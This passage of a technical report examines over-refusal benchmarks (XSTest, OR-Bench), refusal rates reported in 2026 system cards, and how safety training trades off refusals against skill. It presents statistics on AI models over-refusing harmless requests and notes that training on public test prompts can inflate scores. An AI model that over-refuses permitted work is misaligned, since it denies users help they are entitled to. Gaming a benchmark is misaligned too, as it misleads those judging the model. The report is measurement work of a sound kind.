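XSTest and OR-Bench use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because modern models rarely refuse ordinary ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that complies with everything gets a perfect score on the safe ones.

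A judge reads each response and decides whether it is a full answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used GPT-4o as the judge and counted only full answers as successes. Other studies count only full refusals as failures, so a model that often gives partial answers can score differently from one paper to another. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes less compute, but it misses refusals that are worded differently and counts answers that begin with an apology as refusals.

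XSTest measures over-refusal with only 250 prompts, which limits what it can detect. Each prompt is worth 0.4 percentage points, so the 1.2% over-refusal that Beacon reports for Qwen3-8B is three prompts. A model that refuses none of the 250 could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2% on similar prompts. The prompts are also short and in English, and because they are public, developers may have trained on them or on close copies.

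OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Language models wrote them by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky, and other models checked the results. It also has about 1,000 hard prompts and 600 harmful ones. Scoring the whole collection with a model as judge is expensive, so OR-Bench used phrase matching for the full set and a model judge for the hard set.

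This method produces more variety than a few people could write, but it relies on models to classify the prompts as harmless. Some of the prompts are arguably not harmless, so refusing them isn't clearly an error. The hard set also consists of prompts that several strong models refused, so its refusal rates are a poor guide to how often users would be refused. Training on the larger collection can improve the score without improving the model's judgement elsewhere, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' rule-lookup experiment.

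Both tests consist mainly of single questions, so they miss a model that becomes evasive later in a conversation. They also don't measure how good the answers are. A developer can fill some of these gaps with a sample of real requests, paired comparisons of helpfulness, and harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful training data.

### Refusals in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) charts safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra does better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to add unnecessary or judgemental caveats. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives an earlier model's refusal rate on harmless requests with rich context as 0.04%, or one in 2,500,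 which is far too low for a test the size of XSTest to measure.

Results from different developers are hard to compare. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also warns against comparing scores between its own system cards, because the policies, graders and prompts change.

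A model's refusal rate can also vary by user and type of request. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, and it applies stricter limits to users under 18. Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated on security tasks for agents, Opus 5.5 helped with dual-use and harmless requests most often but refused malicious ones least often. By contrast, the company found that an earlier model, Sonnet 5, refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

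Some of the refusals that users see come from separate classifiers rather than the model. Anthropic runs classifiers that can block a request, and for Fable 5.1 it chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity that it expects to block some harmless uses. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations without such safeguards, so the results measure the model alone. To diagnose problems with the reward, a developer also has to test the model without these safeguards, because changing the reward won't stop a classifier from blocking harmless requests.

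These rates don't show which training choice caused a refusal, because Astra's developers changed many things at once, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Finding the effect of one reward term would require the kind of control run described above.

### The cost to general skill

Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper "Safety Tax" popularised that term for the reasoning ability a model loses when developers add safety training after reasoning training. Their evidence came mainly from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what a penalty in the reward would do.

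*PolicyAlign* compares several kinds of safety training on the same models. Its own method uses no reward. A strong language model uses a set of written safety rules to generate requests that would break them. Each request then goes to two copies of the model being trained, a teacher that is also given the rules and a student that is not. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Wu and colleagues keep the requests where the rules make the biggest difference, which are those where the student assigns its own response a much higher probability than the teacher does.

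They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning and three reinforcement-learning methods: AlphaAlign, NSPO and GRPO+Policy. GRPO+Policy took its reward from a model given the rules. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its harmful column averages the success rates of harmful requests on four tests.

| Training | Harmful | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
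| None | 31.5% | 94.4% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| None, rules in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Supervised | 8.0% | 81.6% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| AlphaAlign | 8.0% | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| NSPO | 8.2% | 84.8% | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| GRPO+Policy | 7.5% | 82.0% | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 51.3% | 54.2% |

Supervised training lowered scores the most, by 6 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 13 on MATH-500. Two of the three reinforcement-learning methods lowered them by only about 1 point on each test. But all three made the model refuse about 10% more of the harmless XSTest prompts. General skill and over-refusal can therefore change independently, and a developer who tests only mathematics and knowledge would miss the increase in refusals.

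The NSPO row covers over-refusal, which the method's own evaluation did not test. NSPO's gradient projection kept the model's general skill almost intact, but it did not stop the model from refusing more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Compliance on XSTest fell by 8 to 10 points on each of the three models on which Wu and colleagues tried NSPO.

Putting the rules in the prompt without any training cut compliance with harmless prompts by 9 points on this model and by 23 on Llama-3.2-3B. The student learns from a teacher that has the same rules in its prompt, yet the Llama student answered 90% of the harmless prompts, compared with 69% for the original model with the rules in its prompt. This is probably because the student is trained only on harmful requests, so it isn't trained to copy the teacher's caution on harmless ones. Some of that caution still carried over, as *PolicyAlign*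 lowered compliance with harmless prompts by 2 to 7 points across the four models tested.

The 4-point lead over NSPO on XSTest amounts to only ten prompts. Wu and colleagues also capped every response at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off long solutions in MATH-500. The untrained model scored 53.4% there, but 77.2% in another study's evaluation, so part of the apparent loss in mathematics could come from a change in answer length. The three reinforcement-learning methods did use safety rewards, but Wu and colleagues didn't vary the weight of a penalty or give the formula for GRPO+Policy's reward. Their results therefore don't show whether a larger penalty reduces skill more.

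### Training on correct answers alone

The opposite concern is that training for skill weakens safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues studied models trained with a KL term and a reward for correct mathematics or working code, but no safety penalty. They used five sets of harmful prompts to compare each model before and after training.

Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered harmfulness, scored from 0 to 4, by an average of 0.02, and the share of harmful responses by an average of 3 percentage points. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.83 and the share by 25 percentage points. They conclude that verifiable rewards avoid the trade-off between safety and capability.

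The details are less reassuring. These are the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with harmful responses measured on 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 81.6% | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 82.2% | 15.7% |
| Supervised, OpenThinker | 60.0% | 93.2% | 27.5% |
| Supervised, s1.1 | 53.3% | 91.6% | 50.3% |

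The reinforcement-learning model solved one more of the 30 AIME problems than before. It had changed much less than the supervised models, which were also trained on different data, so it had less opportunity to lose its safety training. But its harmful responses on BeaverTails still rose by almost 6 points. Much of the favourable average comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained considerable skill while becoming less harmful on most of the tests. But that model had given harmful responses to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts before training, so it had few safeguards to lose. The study didn't measure over-refusal.

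Its theory is useful for safety penalties all the same. Let $s$ be a response's safety, $g$ its chance of being correct and $w = e^{g/\beta}$. For the best policy under the KL objective, average safety changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

If safety and correctness are independent among the reference model's responses to a prompt, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Like other results about the best policy, this result treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the effect of mathematics training on the model's response to a harmful request. Cho and colleagues also give a bound for cases without independence, but it is too loose to be useful at the tiny values of $\beta$ they used. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, the bound allows safety to change by 1, which is the whole range of safety values.

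A safety penalty makes the reward depend on safety deliberately, so independence can't hold. But we can swap the roles and ask what the penalty does to helpfulness $h$. Starting from the best policy without a penalty, which the first control run approximates, average helpfulness changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(h, w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}, \qquad w = e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$$

where the subscript means that the responses come from that policy. A developer can estimate this on harmless prompts before training with the penalty. Suppose the control policy answers 90% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the scorer gives answers a cost of 0.05 and refusals 0. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that the share of answers will fall to 55%. A cost of 0.05 looks like a clean bill of health on a scorer's own accuracy test, where anything below 0.5 counts as safe.
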